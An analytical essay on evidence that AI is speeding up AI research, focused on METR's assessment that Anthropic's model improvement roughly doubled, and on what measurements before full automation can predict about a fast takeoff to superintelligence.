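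Huxiu also proposes testing whether an improved system is better than its predecessor at producing the next improvement, which bears more directly on the interval's length. One research system, AIDE², ran unattended for eight days and found seven successively better versions of itself. The later versions did better on new tasks, but nobody has shown that they were better at improving themselves. A company could test this by giving an old version and a new one the same starting system and budget, then comparing how much each improves that system.

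### Tidy tasks and real work

All of METR's original tasks have automatic scoring. Witkin adds that none involves working with other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Research often involves all three. He also considers METR's sample of human participants too small and too close to its own staff to represent programmers in general.

Kwa and colleagues tested the first complaint by scoring their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This is a fair reply for the tasks in the suite, though even the messier ones had a clear score. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and warned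 that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a week-long horizon on checkable tasks can therefore have a horizon close to zero on designing evaluations, which METR's researchers do routinely.

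#### OpenAI's chart

The most direct evidence about real research comes from OpenAI. In September 2026, it published its agents' success rates from January to July on internal tasks of different lengths. The technology writer Ramez Naam saw no growth in those results. In November, OpenAI extended the series and changed its method. Naam now sees growth between June and October, but far slower than METR's trend.

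By one estimate, OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. This is higher than OpenAI's own figure because it allows for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. A similar chart from Google gives about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of that gap arises because task length depends on whose working time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained the code, and AI performance matched the contractors' times. If OpenAI and Google measure tasks by how long their own experts would take, dividing the gap by the same factor leaves a 2- to 8-fold difference. That is one to three doublings, or four months to a year at the recent pace. Naam knows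 about this effect but argues that it can't explain a gap this large.

A slower trend would matter more than a fixed gap, since it would push full automation further away every month. But researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. Suppose they gave agents only 15-minute tasks with clear instructions in January, and by October also gave them vague ones that the researchers used to do themselves. The success rate on 15-minute tasks could stay the same even though the agents had become much better.

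Anthropic's internal data suggest the opposite. Anthropic sorts coding sessions by difficulty, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended problems rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. A Claude model judged the outcomes, and the company warns that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term. Sorting by difficulty only partly corrects for this, since the problems classed as "open-ended" in May may differ from those in November.

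Either company could settle much of this by saving a random sample of requests from January, along with the code and data as they were at the time, and running each new model on it. Experts could then judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Growth in horizons on that fixed sample would be a much better guide to when full automation will arrive than growth on METR's suite or on the tasks researchers delegate each month.

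## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Task horizons now grow much faster than the world's stock of chips, which could mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. To confirm this, an analyst has to show that capability is growing faster than it used to, and then work out how much of the extra growth came from compute, staff, data, new training methods and help from AI.

METR attempted both steps inside Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Public measures of progress look much steadier, and Anthropic's redactions make METR's result hard to check.

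### Finding a change in the rate

A simple way to measure acceleration is to fit one straight line to capability scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. The ECI suits this method because steady growth in effective compute produces a straight line. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so a tenfold increase every year adds about 15 points a year. A company's effective compute grows about tenfold a year if its training compute grows 3.3-fold and its algorithmic efficiency threefold. If AI speeds up research, the line should get steeper.

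Faster progress takes time to detect. If a company's pace doubles from 15 points a year to 30, its best model will be less than four points above the old trend after three months, and one unusually good training run could produce the same gap.

A one-time jump can also look like a faster rate of progress. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, and a new training method adds another 15 points once. The company gains 30 points that year, as it would if its pace had doubled. The two cases differ only from the following year, when the company gains 15 points rather than the 30 it would gain at double the pace.

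An analyst who searches for a date when progress sped up will tend to find an acceleration that isn't real, because the trend line through noisy scores usually looks steeper after some date.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

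thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it could see. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and surveys of individual teams. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out. So METR could analyse the scores in detail but could not freely test the models that produced them.

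The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a plainer version of the result, which is that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

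Other calculations give different answers:

| Calculation | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The confidence interval reflects noise in the scores under one method of analysis. The range in the last row shows how the estimate varies with the method, and its lower end would mean almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval.

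Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. The first is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would not be real. For example, a recent pace of 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 15 but only 1.4 times an earlier pace of 20. The second is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case comparing them would hide some of Anthropic's real progress.

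The AECI also covers mainly well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe as those a program or a language model can grade. METR found in its own tests that models were still poor at designing AI evaluations, so progress on that sort of work may not have sped up nearly as much. We can therefore infer less from the 1.9 about the interval, which also depends on work that nobody can grade automatically.

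METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists signs that some growth rates have recently risen further and mentions evidence that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the doubling, though they disagreed among themselves. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Such low expectations were reasonable because improvements get harder to find and much of past progress came from adding compute. To double the pace without faster growth in compute, a company must enormously increase some other input.

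### Why the public trend looks steady

The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose fairly steadily, by 14 to 16 points a year, from 2024 to September 2026. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025 and released its best models promptly, the score would have risen by close to 30 points over the following year.

The difference may be partly because METR studied a single company. The public trend follows whichever company is ahead, so a company that is behind can improve faster than the trend by catching up. Suppose the industry's best score rises from 150 to 165 in a year, while one company's score rises from 142 to 165. That company has gained 23 points, about 1.5 times the industry's 15, even though the industry's best score rose at its usual rate.

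Unreleased models may matter more than released ones. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report but had no plans to release it.

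A company can unintentionally hide an acceleration by waiting longer to release its models. Suppose its best internal model gains 15 points a year until October 2025 and 30 points a year afterwards. In 2025 the company releases each model one month after finishing it, but by October 2026 it waits six months. Its newest public model is then the one it finished in April 2026, which is about 16 points better than the newest public model a year earlier. Outsiders see almost the old pace, although the best internal model gained 30 points over that year. If the company had always waited six months, outsiders would see the whole acceleration, but half a year late.

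thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's real models. Judging by the released ones alone, a reader could say that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of the unreleased models don't fit that story, and they are also what raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

Adding unreleased models can create its own bias unless the earlier trend treats models the same way. If an analyst dates older models by their release and newer ones by the end of their training, the recent line covers too short a period. Moving the last point of a one-year line two months earlier makes the line 20% steeper, which would turn a true ratio of 1.6 into 1.9. Dating every model by the end of its training would avoid this.

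Other public data can give a false impression of acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of the frontier companies other than Google. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth speeds up. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the next. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it makes up most of the total. If it can, that would be a real acceleration for the industry.

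### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company that triples its compute every year makes steady progress, which appears as a straight line on the ECI. If the line gets steeper, something must have started to grow faster or to have a larger effect.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation other than AI, did not cause the acceleration. But Anthropic could have increased its experimental compute more quickly, hired better researchers, bought better data or discovered a training method that happened to work very well. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

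Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. The task horizons METR measures began to grow faster in 2024, before studies had clearly shown any uplift from AI. New methods such as large-scale reinforcement learning are a more likely cause of that change, and a similar discovery could have contributed to Anthropic's speedup.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't reproduce this number because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. The public evidence consists of the finding about training compute, staff members' own accounts of how much AI helps them, and METR's judgement after seeing the rest of the evidence.

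The 80% applies only to the extra progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The 80% also describes October 2026, and AI's share was smaller a year earlier. If its share averaged 60% over the year, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old one.

#### Could AI have done that much?

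Cotra checks the attribution to AI by estimating how much faster researchers would have to work to produce the acceleration. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute, and growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Researchers would have to speed up by more than that, because algorithmic progress also depends on experimental compute. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the required speedup in researchers' work is the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. Allowing for some doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, she estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

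The same calculation works with the ECI figures. The table assumes that the old pace was 15 points a year and that training compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year.

| Pace of capability growth | Yearly gain in effective compute | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Pace of algorithmic progress | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 10-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 times | 20-fold | 6-fold | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
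| 1.9 times | 80-fold | 24-fold | 2.9 times | 8 |
| 3 times | 1,000-fold | 310-fold | 5.1 times | 26 |

These figures make it easier to believe the informal poll in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12. At a labour weight of 0.55, that uplift would make research 3.9 times as fast, but capability would improve only about 2.4 times as fast, because training compute supplied about half of the earlier growth in capability and has not sped up. At a labour weight of a third, capability would improve 1.6 times as fast. Both capability figures are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

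The agreement is weak confirmation, since METR gave the poll little weight and the calculation assumes that AI caused the whole speedup. It does show that AI could have caused all of it only if researchers' uplift were large. If their uplift is closer to Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 from coding agents, AI could account for a pace of roughly 1.3 times the old one, and something else would have to explain the rest.

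The table also bears on whether a shortage of experimental compute limits research. If labour and compute had equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort. Algorithms would then improve at most twice as fast, and capability only about 1.5 times as fast. So if AI did make Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, labour must be a better substitute for compute than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. The evidence is not decisive, because the lower end of METR's confidence interval, with the same 80% share, gives a speedup from AI of only 1.4 times, which is below the 1.5 limit.

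METR looked for such limits directly and found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, according to thezvi. A year is also short compared with some forecasts of the interval, and a fully automated laboratory may face different limits from those on current AI-assisted research.

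#### The redactions

METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the speed-up would increase the risks METR worries about.

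The explanation is plausible for details of training methods. It is less convincing for totals such as headcount growth or points gained each year, because publishing them would help outsiders check the attribution without revealing much to competitors. METR took no money and has no obvious reason to exaggerate, so its judgement deserves a lot of weight. But its team disagreed about what the evidence meant, and outsiders cannot tell whether they disagreed about details or the main conclusion.

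### Is the rate still climbing?

Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in September 2026, before METR published its assessment. He argued that AI had reached a higher level of capability, but that its rate of improvement had not kept rising. In an intelligence explosion, each gain makes the next one come sooner, so the trend should keep getting steeper. The feedback loop from AI's help with research would have to be much stronger than anything visible in the data to have that effect.

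The public evidence supported him. Epoch AI's index was close to a straight line, and OpenAI's chart of its agents' success on internal tasks looked flat to him. AI was already writing most of the code at Anthropic, so if coding had been the main obstacle to faster progress, some speedup should have been visible.

METR's findings count against part of this argument. The rate of progress seems to have risen at one leading company, and the clearest evidence comes from models that were not public when Naam wrote. But a single year of data can't easily distinguish a one-time increase in the rate from a continuing one.

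A faster pace of algorithmic progress is hard to maintain because researchers use up the easier improvements sooner. If AI gives research effort a single boost that doubles the pace, then gives no further boost, the pace falls to about 1.35 times its old level after a year and 1.15 times after two, assuming $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.6$. Cotra makes this point in reply to the idea that a doubling is modest. With human staff growing only at its usual rate, AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She therefore thinks today's uplift may be about ten, higher than the four to nine needed at the start.

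The research equation gives an idea of how strong the loop has to be. Suppose Anthropic keeps gaining 28.5 ECI points a year, 1.9 times the old pace of 15. Algorithmic efficiency then has to rise 24-fold a year. At $r = 1$, research effort must grow just as fast. People and experimental compute supply a factor of three, as before, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of eight. Spread over 28.5 points, that is

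$$\frac{\ln 8}{28.5} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7% more research effort for each point. Self-sustaining acceleration at $r = 1$ requires about 15%. A loop half as strong as that could hold the doubled pace for as long as companies kept adding people and chips at the usual rate, but it could not keep accelerating by itself.

So METR's result and Naam's argument can both be right. AI may have doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, and the feedback loop may still be too weak to cause runaway acceleration. The 7% could also be an underestimate. Progress responds to extra effort with a delay, so if AI's contribution grew quickly during 2026, much of its effect may not have appeared yet. That could explain why successive estimates rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9, though one or two unusually good models could also explain the rise.

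OpenAI's updated chart still gives Naam's view some support, because the growth he now sees in it is slow. If AI were doubling the speed of progress everywhere, improvement on real research tasks should be easier to find. Either OpenAI's researchers have been giving their agents harder tasks, or the acceleration is mostly limited to work that a program can grade.

How much Anthropic's best model improves between October 2026 and April 2027 will test these readings. The gain should be roughly 15 points if the doubled pace continues, closer to 7 or 8 if 2026 brought only a single jump, and well above 15 if the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

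### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has made a doubling of progress one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026. The company reaches the threshold, which it calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, if it meets two conditions:

- It observes or expects overall capability to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
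- It can plausibly attribute this to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A threshold based on the pace of progress covers what tests of individual skills can miss. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Skill tests have also become less useful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to show further progress. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but noticeably less confidently.

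In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

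The criticism is fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 means nothing when the uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3. Yet a reader of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below the line. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

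In September, Anthropic judged that it had not yet reached the threshold. By early November, it said in its pre-IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, arguing that METR's two main conclusions, that the pace has doubled and that AI is the main cause, match the policy's two conditions.

Her reading is reasonable, though the wording is open to dispute. The policy compares the present with the fastest sustained rate of the past, while METR compares it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic once sustained a pace 25% above that average, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. METR also suspects that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster. The policy also refers to overall capability, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

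The attribution is also debatable. An effect of 1.7 is too small if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but 80% is plenty if AI only has to be the main reason for it. The word "plausibly" favours Cotra, and so does the first condition, which Anthropic can meet by expecting a doubling rather than observing one. If a company considers a factor above two plausible and its models keep improving, it has to explain why it doesn't expect to reach two.

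An early-warning threshold should err on the side of triggering too soon. This one depends on a ratio of two slopes, which takes months of data to estimate. Anthropic, which has to act on the result, also chooses the baseline, the index and the models to include. It could remove much of the room for argument by fixing those choices in advance.

McCandlish has promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands against the policy. The report would be most useful if it gave the AECI score and training end date of every model, released or not, and the yearly growth in staff, experimental compute and spending on AI agents. Outsiders could then estimate the change in pace themselves and check whether ordinary inputs grew fast enough to explain it.

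## Can measurements taken before full automation predict the pace after it?

The day after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. All the measurements behind that claim come from companies where people still direct the research. The forecast therefore depends on AI continuing to speed up research in much the same way once people no longer take part.

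### Cotra's extrapolation

The argument goes from an observed speed-up to a forecast in five steps:

1. Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as they used to.
2. AI is the main reason.
3. AI must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two, perhaps tenfold by now, because progress also depends on compute and ideas get harder to find.
4. Better models speed up researchers further, and faster research produces better models sooner.
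5. This continues until AI is superintelligent.

Cotra compares the tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days while one day passes outside. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of people, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work as one person.

The evidence gets weaker towards the end of the argument:

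| Claim | Measurements that support it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has doubled | Benchmark scores of Anthropic's released and unreleased models | Other companies, and work that nobody can grade automatically |
| AI is the main cause | Training compute did not grow faster, and staff report large gains from AI | How much data, new methods and experimental compute contributed |
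| Researchers work about ten times as fast | Informal staff polls that gave a figure of about 12 | Kwa's estimate from code output is only about 2.5 |
| Progress compounds | METR's trial, in which a newer model made people 1.8 times as fast at one task | Returns to research effort, and how well labour can replace compute |
| Compounding lasts until superintelligence | None directly | How far software can improve, and how research works without people |

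The table omits task horizons and AI's share of research work because they mainly help predict when full automation will happen. They provide little evidence that progress will compound afterwards.

### How much compounding does the forecast need?

A year of progress at about twice the old pace doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. Suppose Anthropic's pace jumped to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025 and stayed there. The company would then make 1.9 years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, in the year to October 2026, and the same amount in the year to October 2027. But the pace would also average 1.9 over the first year if it climbed smoothly from 1 to 3.2. If it grew by the same factor over the second year, the company would make $1.9 \times 3.2$, or about 6.1, years' worth of progress in that year.

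Forethought estimates that expert-level and superhuman AI researchers are about six years' worth of progress apart. The table shows how long that progress would take, starting from Anthropic's position in October 2026.

| Pace from October 2026 | Time to make six years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| Falls back to the old pace | 6 years |
| Stays at 1.9 times the old pace | 38 months |
| Starts at 1.9 and doubles every year | 20 months |
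| Starts at 1.9 and doubles every six months | 15 months |
| Starts at 3.2 and keeps growing 3.2-fold a year | 12 months |

The last row roughly matches Cotra's conclusion, but the second row fits the same average and gives a wait of more than three years. This is why thezvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in acceleration can move the dates dramatically. None of the rows includes the progress Anthropic still has to make before full automation.

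Some evidence suggests that AI's contribution is climbing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, uses an AI-caused speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the effect of those other causes faded while AI's grew, the total pace could have stayed level throughout the year. The total would then rise only if AI's contribution kept growing after the other causes had gone.

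The two readings' predictions should soon diverge. Over the six months to April 2027, a constant pace of 1.9 implies a gain of about 14 ECI points, while the smooth climb implies about 33.

#### Three links in the loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks which parts of the feedback loop METR's findings strengthen. He divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

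Davidson concludes that the link from better models to research labour is much stronger than he had thought, because Anthropic's effective labour seems to have grown enormously while its models' scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress. He also raises his estimate of how much progress each unit of effort produces, but only a little, because part of the speed-up in late 2025 seems to have come from progress becoming easier.

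The speed-up could point to a stronger loop even if AI did not cause it. If AI added little labour, then either progress became easier for some other reason, which also strengthens the loop, or Anthropic's hiring or experimental compute grew unusually fast. Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show whether hiring or compute did.

Davidson changes his mind least about how labour contributes to total effort. If the pace of progress doubles without faster growth in training compute, that is evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps. But it doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute will eventually limit progress to several times today's pace.

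Such a limit would rule out a runaway explosion but not a short interval. For example, at five times today's pace, Anthropic would make more than nine years' worth of progress a year. If six years' worth is enough for superintelligence, the interval could last less than eight months. Compute would lengthen the interval a lot only if the limit were much lower or superintelligence required much more progress.

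### Growth spurts

Even a real acceleration could be one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI improves only part of the training process. Their model adds up the compute costs of two stages:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Here $A$ is overall efficiency, and AI improves the efficiency of the second stage, $A_2$, but not that of the first, $A_1$. A 1% gain in $A_2$ raises overall efficiency by 1% times the second stage's share of the compute. As AI reduces the compute the second stage needs, that share shrinks, so each further 1% gain in $A_2$ raises overall efficiency by less.

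Suppose training uses 100 units of compute, 90 of them in a stage where a program can quickly check whether a change helped. AI doubles that stage's efficiency once in the first quarter, twice in the second, three times in the third and four times in the fourth. The other 10 units stay the same.

| Quarter | Total compute at the end | Gain in overall efficiency during the quarter | Improvable stage's share at the end |
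|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 1.8-fold | 82% |
| Second | 21 | 2.6-fold | 53% |
| Third | 11.4 | 1.9-fold | 12% |
| Fourth | 10.1 | 1.1-fold | 1% |

Halfway through the year, the company has already achieved a 4.7-fold gain, and the total can't exceed tenfold. An analyst would see progress accelerating at that point and might extrapolate explosive growth. A test of AI's skill at the improvable stage would show acceleration until the end of the year, long after overall progress had stalled, because AI's work gets faster every quarter.

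Anthropic's AI research could be in a temporary acceleration now. METR found that AI there could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, as one would expect if AI mainly improved the parts that are easy to check. But people with AI assistance may also be improving the harder parts faster. To find out whether the acceleration is temporary, the company could record efficiency gains for each part of training, along with that part's share of compute. If the gains come mostly from parts that use a shrinking share of compute, the acceleration won't last.

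If a spurt of progress ends before full automation, the interval would start later but would not necessarily be longer. Full automation requires AI to do at least as well as people at the slow stage too, so progress would pick up again at that point. Anyone who measured the pace during the stall would therefore expect a longer interval than the one that followed.

### Research skill without broad skill

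Algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating without bringing superintelligence much closer, because AI's broader skills might not keep up. The growth of those skills depends on how fast efficiency grows and how much each gain in efficiency improves them. If efficiency grows twice as fast but each gain helps half as much, broader skills grow no faster than before.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest why efficiency might come to help less. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so larger models alone might be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms. In other practical fields, AI may also need data that nobody has collected. For acceleration in broad skills to sustain itself, the loop must therefore also be strong enough to make up for any decline in how much efficiency helps.

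Toner and colleagues found that participants in their workshop disagreed about such a lag in broad skills largely because they disagreed about how much data AI needs to learn a new task and how far a field depends on slow trial and error. Simulations and automated laboratories could speed up trial and error in some fields, but nobody knows in how many. If AI learns quickly from little data and can avoid most of the delay from trial and error, research skill should spread fast. Otherwise, large effects outside the companies will lag behind automated research, giving governments some time to respond.

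Part of this can be tested before full automation. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether AI needs less data to learn as research becomes more automated. For example, a company could give successive models the same few hundred records from an unfamiliar field, such as chemical plant operation, and compare their performance. If models improved quickly at writing training code but hardly at all on this test, the broader skills would probably lag.

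Existing data suggest that progress on real research work may lag behind benchmark scores. Anthropic's benchmark scores have accelerated, while Naam finds a widening gap between benchmark forecasts and OpenAI's results on its own research work. A narrow acceleration would produce this pattern. But the two findings come from different companies, and Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published results as detailed as OpenAI's. One company would have to publish both measures to show whether its benchmark gains carry over to its real work.

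### When the easy gains run out

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model is about how soon AI uses up the improvements within its reach, just as pickers run out of low apples first. Suppose an area of research has 1,000 possible improvements and people find ten a month. A new AI system finds 50 a month but can reach only the easiest 300. For nearly six months, research goes about six times as fast. Then the system finds nothing more, and people have to work on the harder 700. They may find fewer than ten a month, because some of the improvements they used to find were easy ones.

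The agents in METR's NanoGPT study ran out of improvements in much this way. In the example, though, a second model could keep the fast pace going if it arrived within six months and found another 300 improvements. Measuring uplift doesn't show whether a company is about to run out of improvements or will have its next model in time. Counting the improvements that a new model finds after the old one has stopped would be more useful, because it measures how much further each generation can go.

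Full automation by definition means that AI can find every improvement people can. Running out of easy gains is therefore mainly a reason to expect the interval between full automation and superhuman systems to start later. It could also make the interval longer, because weaker models will already have found many of the easy improvements. A superhuman researcher would need exactly the improvements that people can't find, and past research provides little evidence of how many of those exist.

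### Removing the last human step

Measurements taken before full automation could also lead us to underestimate the pace after it. In the earlier example of a project with ten tasks, AI does nine of them 100 times as fast as people, but a person still needs nine days for the tenth. Automating that last task makes research labour about 50 times as productive, a sudden jump that would not appear in any earlier trend in uplift.

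The effect of full automation on progress depends on how well labour can replace experimental compute. If the two have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research effort rises about sevenfold when AI takes over the last task. If the elasticity is 0.5, it rises by about 50%. The two cases look similar while people remain the bottleneck, because doubling labour has nearly the same effect in both.

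Davidson stresses that full automation would make AI progress much faster even if the feedback loop were too weak to accelerate it further. An extrapolation like Cotra's could therefore correctly predict a short interval even if the compounding it relies on doesn't occur.

A LessWrong commenter replying to *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* goes further, suggesting that superintelligence may depend on an ability that AI can increase but humanity barely can, such as producing good designs after very few experiments. AI might also quickly develop theory that would have taken people a thousand years. Measurements of human research would then be no more useful for predicting the pace of AI research than counting the years before a new virus appears is for predicting how fast it will spread.

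The post's author replies that the first automated researchers will probably resemble a very large human workforce, especially while people still manage them, so an explosion is less likely to start if the returns to human research are too low for progress to accelerate. This seems right about the early part of the interval, but as the commenter points out, if AI at one level of capability fails to set off an explosion, AI at the next level still might. Since nobody can measure the missing ability in advance, this possibility is a good reason to forecast a wide range of intervals, though it isn't a good reason to expect a short one.

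### Would better data bring the experts together?

Toner and colleagues doubt that measurements taken before full automation would predict the pace after it. Most participants with strong views at a 2025 workshop expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or a plateau while AI was still worse than people in some important areas. Each group held assumptions it could use to explain away evidence for the other side.

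For example, a participant who expects slow progress might point out that AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard. One who expects fast progress can reply that the model only lacks suitable software and will catch up as soon as someone builds it. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress expect this to speed up work on the rest. Those who expect slow progress can reply that the automated tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so faster progress only brings the next obstacle sooner.

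Their expectations also overlap in the early stages. Two of the report's scenarios start with the same small gains. In one, AI's boost to research grows from about 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and a thousandfold. In the other, AI automates more and more of the research, but each round of improvement is too small to drive the next, and capabilities level off.

The author of *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* avoided some of this problem by writing down in January 2026 which results would be persuasive and how much. A later reader can check events against the list, and the author can't easily reinterpret an unwelcome result. Some of the main entries are:

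| Evidence for a fast takeoff | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips stops growing quickly | Strong |
| A good randomised trial shows that gains from research labour compound | Strong |
| Researchers with few chips keep making large contributions | Strong |
| Improvements found in small experiments work in large models | Strong |
| Companies keep making up for a shortage of compute with talent | Medium |
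| AI greatly speeds up coding | Weak |

The list gives coding little weight because the ability to choose good research problems will probably be the main constraint after full automation. It also describes shorter doubling times in algorithmic progress as hard to interpret unless researchers can separate the effect of labour from that of experimental compute.

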